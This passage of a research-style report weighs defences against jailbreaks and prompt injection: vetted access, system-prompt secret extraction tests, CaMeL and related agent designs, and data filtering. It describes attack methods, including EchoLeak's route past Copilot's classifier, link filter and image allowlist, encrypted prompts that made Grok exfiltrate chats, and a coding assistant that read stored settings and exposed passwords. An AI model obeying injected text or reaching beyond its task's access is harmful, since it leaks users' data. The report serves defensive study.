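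Anthropic also changed its monitoring. It had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study and repair jailbreaks, and admitted that this hurt it with customers. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible companies use the model without data retention until a replacement system was ready, which would have left it with less data from those customers for detecting new attacks.

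### Fable, Mythos and the choice of users

Anthropic acknowledges that, for high-risk tasks, honest use differs from harmful use in who is doing the work and with what permission. A request's wording can't establish either, so the company reserves Mythos for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it recently expanded the two programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for access.

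This limits who can reach a capability, and if professionals have another route to the strongest tools, Fable's classifiers can be stricter with everyone else. But Fable runs on the same weights as Mythos, so it still has the dangerous abilities behind its classifiers. A universal jailbreak would give an anonymous user much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted ones. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, offers firmer protection because no prompt can give it skills it lacks.

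Vetting has its own failures. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for an earlier version of Mythos. According to the report, officials suspected that one addition, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Strict vetting also excludes organisations that need help with defence, and Moussouris expects that most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

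Some of them may get part of that help through Claude Security, a narrower product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It now runs on Mythos 5.1, so its customers can benefit from the stronger model on one defensive task without open-ended access to it.

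## Does limiting reach hold when the model is fooled?

Access tiers like Anthropic's control who can use a model. Limits on session reach have to work later, once an attacker's text is already in the context. Supporters say these limits don't depend on the model resisting the attack. A fair test is therefore to assume the attack has fooled the model and see what the attacker gets.

### Secrets in the system prompt

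A secret in the context is the simplest case to test. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. The researchers work at Swept AI, a security-testing company, and the University of Michigan. They had a second language model try to extract the secrets, sending ten prompts in each round. It rewrote the prompts that scored best, analysed the chatbot's refusals, and tried strategies it had underused. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

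Software scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret in the reply, 0.10 for the chatbot's persona name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. A score of 0.9, which the three secrets alone would reach, counted as a critical leak.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by text patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
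| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check for text from the system prompt | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output check | None in 500 rounds |

None of the defences had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look much safer. A stronger model delayed the leaks but did not prevent them. With default safety settings and no added defence, GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 300.

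The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In repeated runs, alone and combined with the other defences, it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. (That is the researchers' count. The six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.)

This perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact text. The filter had already blocked almost any reply that the scoring would have counted as a leak. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and scored zero. Deep and colleagues concede this. The attacking model also developed whichever prompts scored best, so nothing steered it towards encoded leaks.

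The combination without the output check did better than the researchers' conclusions suggest. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for the leak to have included even one secret. Encoded leaks would again have gone unnoticed.

Swept AI sells this kind of testing and recommends its own product in the paper, so an independent repeat would be useful. Like OWASP, the paper advises developers to keep secrets out of prompts, but the researchers did not test this. An attacker might still get the model to misuse the service that holds the secrets, so that service needs its own limits.

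### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An email assistant needs to read email, so email can't be withheld from it the way a password can be withheld from a chatbot. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to let an assistant read untrusted text without obeying it. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models.

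Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL would handle the worker's request in the earlier invoice example like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the worker's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, finds the amount, date and account in each, and pays what is due.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the emails as variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name but never reads.
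3. When the program needs a detail from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed form, such as an account number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

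If an email contains hidden text asking for a confidential contract, the request fails. The program has no step that opens contracts, and the model that reads the email can't add one, however persuasive the hidden text is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

The hidden text can still corrupt the values the program uses. It might make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, and the program would then pay the attacker. Only the policy in the last step can prevent this, for example by allowing payments only to accounts in the company's supplier register. Somebody has to write that policy and keep the register accurate.

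*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results on the AgentDojo benchmark. Under attack, the system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL covers succeeded. It does not cover misleading text, so a poisoned document can still produce a false summary. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak private data indirectly, for example through whether the program hits an error.

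CaMeL treats the user as trusted, because the plan comes from the user's request. It therefore defends against prompt injection but does little against a jailbreak. When the user is the attacker, protection has to come from the permissions on the tools, as in the support assistant whose database returned only one customer's record.

### Six restricted designs

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this standard with current models, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

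| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
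| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted values by name, and a model without tools reads them | Corrupt the values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, an instruction in a single malicious file could lead it to send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then only get the malicious file sent to accounts, which a fake invoice would also have achieved.

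Action selection and context minimisation can also help against jailbreaks, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply both to customer-service chatbots. In one example, a customer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount on a car. The chatbot turns the message into a database query for current offers, and the software then deletes the message so that its wording cannot affect the price in the reply. This works well for a price enquiry but would be awkward in a long conversation, where the chatbot must remember earlier messages.

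### Tasks that resist planning

These designs work best when an agent can plan a task before it reads anything. AgentDojo suits them because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 longer tasks, all of which require the agent to do so. The tasks also include outside instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page asking it to log in.

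Progent applies rules to each tool call and lets a model update those rules during the task. DRIFT makes an initial plan and has a model review departures from it. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |
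| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got the same result in November with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B. An agent that completes nothing gives an attacker very little to exploit, so CaMeL's 0% attack success rate here is not evidence of good security.

The test was also somewhat unfair to CaMeL, which would handle some tasks that depend on untrusted text by asking the user for confirmation. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking. The filter PIGuard did badly too, because it often could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness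 and speed.

The drop in completed tasks is smaller with better models and more predictable tasks. On a set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even a 13.4-point drop is large for a company that wants the agent to do the work.

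Planning is especially hard for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare in advance for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took, for example with a fake cookie notice that led it to a malicious site.

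How much the user leaves to the agent also matters. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested automated attacks on an undefended agent doing banking tasks. The attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, but 14% when the user had specified everything. A precise request therefore offers some protection, though it means more work for the user.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by having software search for better versions of the program that controls what an agent's model sees and which of its tool calls go ahead. With GPT-4o-mini, the version they selected cut attack success from 50% to 3% and completed 28 of the 60 tasks, one more than the original. This is a much better balance than CaMeL's, but without CaMeL's guarantee. The researchers also ran a search for attacks, which found some that beat earlier versions of their defence.

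### Attackers who study the limits

Most of the evidence for limiting reach comes from tests with fixed attacks. Filters also did well on such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this makes confidence in the newer defences premature, and they ran a small adaptive test of Progent with a weak open model.

Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then disguised the malicious action as a routine, authorised step to fool the model that updates Progent's rules. The disguised attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. The attack was probably weak, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers' company,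 LaunchSafe, develops security tools based on the same approach.

An attacker can't persuade ordinary code, so they have to find an action that the rules allow or a route that the rules don't cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues found such a route between agents that each used CaMeL. One agent coordinated the work, another read a database of job applicants, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained hidden instructions to email the data to an outsider as well.

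The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden text as data. But the coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from a user. Each agent followed its own rules, yet the messaging agent sent the data to both Julie and the outsider.

The researchers repaired this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the repair. These were fixed attacks, though, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test could not show how much CaMeL adds to a strong model's own resistance.

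### EchoLeak and its successors

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and the company files that worker can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending one email. The worker only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email along with internal documents, and did not have to click on anything.

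The attack got past three defences. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the text read like a normal request to its human recipient. Code that removed outside links from Copilot's replies did not detect links written in one particular way. A third defence let the worker's browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses could relay a request elsewhere. The browser sent the data out when it tried to load an image in Copilot's reply.

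Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said that it had no evidence of criminal use.

Only the classifier relied on a model's judgement. The link remover and the list of approved addresses were ordinary code, and both had gaps. Limiting Copilot to the worker's permissions did not help, because the attacker wanted files the worker was allowed to read. Keeping outside email and internal files in separate sessions would have stopped the theft, however the attacker worded the email. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These restrictions may cause Copilot to leave relevant information out of its answers.

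SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a web page containing encrypted instructions could make Grok send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. The guardrails scanned the page without decrypting it, but Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them. This is a real example of the gap that Ball and colleagues used in their proof, where the model can read something that the filter cannot. The attack still worked in August, although Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June.

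That same week, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws that involved planting false information in the assistant's memory. Microsoft has patched the flaws. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together called ReLeak.

Features built to limit reach have also failed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in ChatGPT's web previews that let an attacker bypass Lockdown Mode's limits on outgoing requests and extract chat data. A deterministic control can guarantee only that its own rule applies, so it doesn't stop data from leaving by a route the rule doesn't cover.

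### What permissions cannot protect

Some tasks require the data that an operator wants to protect. An assistant that negotiates a purchase needs access to its owner's highest price and has to communicate with the seller. The seller could use a jailbreak to extract the price, and no restriction on permissions can prevent that without making the task impossible. A filter could block the exact figure, but a hint might still give the seller an advantage.

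Permissions also protect only what somebody has configured correctly. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file, so it read the computer's stored settings instead and exposed live passwords. This did not require a jailbreak, because the assistant already had access to the passwords.

Systems that label data have a similar weakness. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system may label it as trusted because it came from the user. FIDES, another design that tracks data this way, also treats unlabelled data as trusted.

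An attacker can also misuse an action that the agent is allowed to take. Suppose a user tells an assistant to read an email and, if it contains a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The email has to influence the calendar for the task to work, so a false email can create a false meeting. The assistant could ask the user to approve each entry, but Anthropic's study of coding agents suggests that frequent approvals give little protection. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

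### Removing knowledge before training

Permissions also don't protect knowledge in the model's weights, so some developers try to remove dangerous text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

Their software searched every training document for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the other version, a classifier reviewed some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

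The researchers tested the models on biology questions that were related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one, and did no better than chance when the questions came without a list of possible answers. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models. Filtering should also help against jailbreaks, since a prompt cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired.

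But a prompt can supply the knowledge that filtering removed. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it as well as the unfiltered one. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its developer removed. Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics and made the model worse at using such passages. No defence the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

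The results also come from small models tested on factual questions. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it still knows.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage. A developer could leave sensitive biology out of the training data, store it in a separate database, and let only trusted users' sessions search it. Ordinary access controls could then protect the knowledge. An untrusted user could still paste in a passage from elsewhere, but would already have the information it contained.
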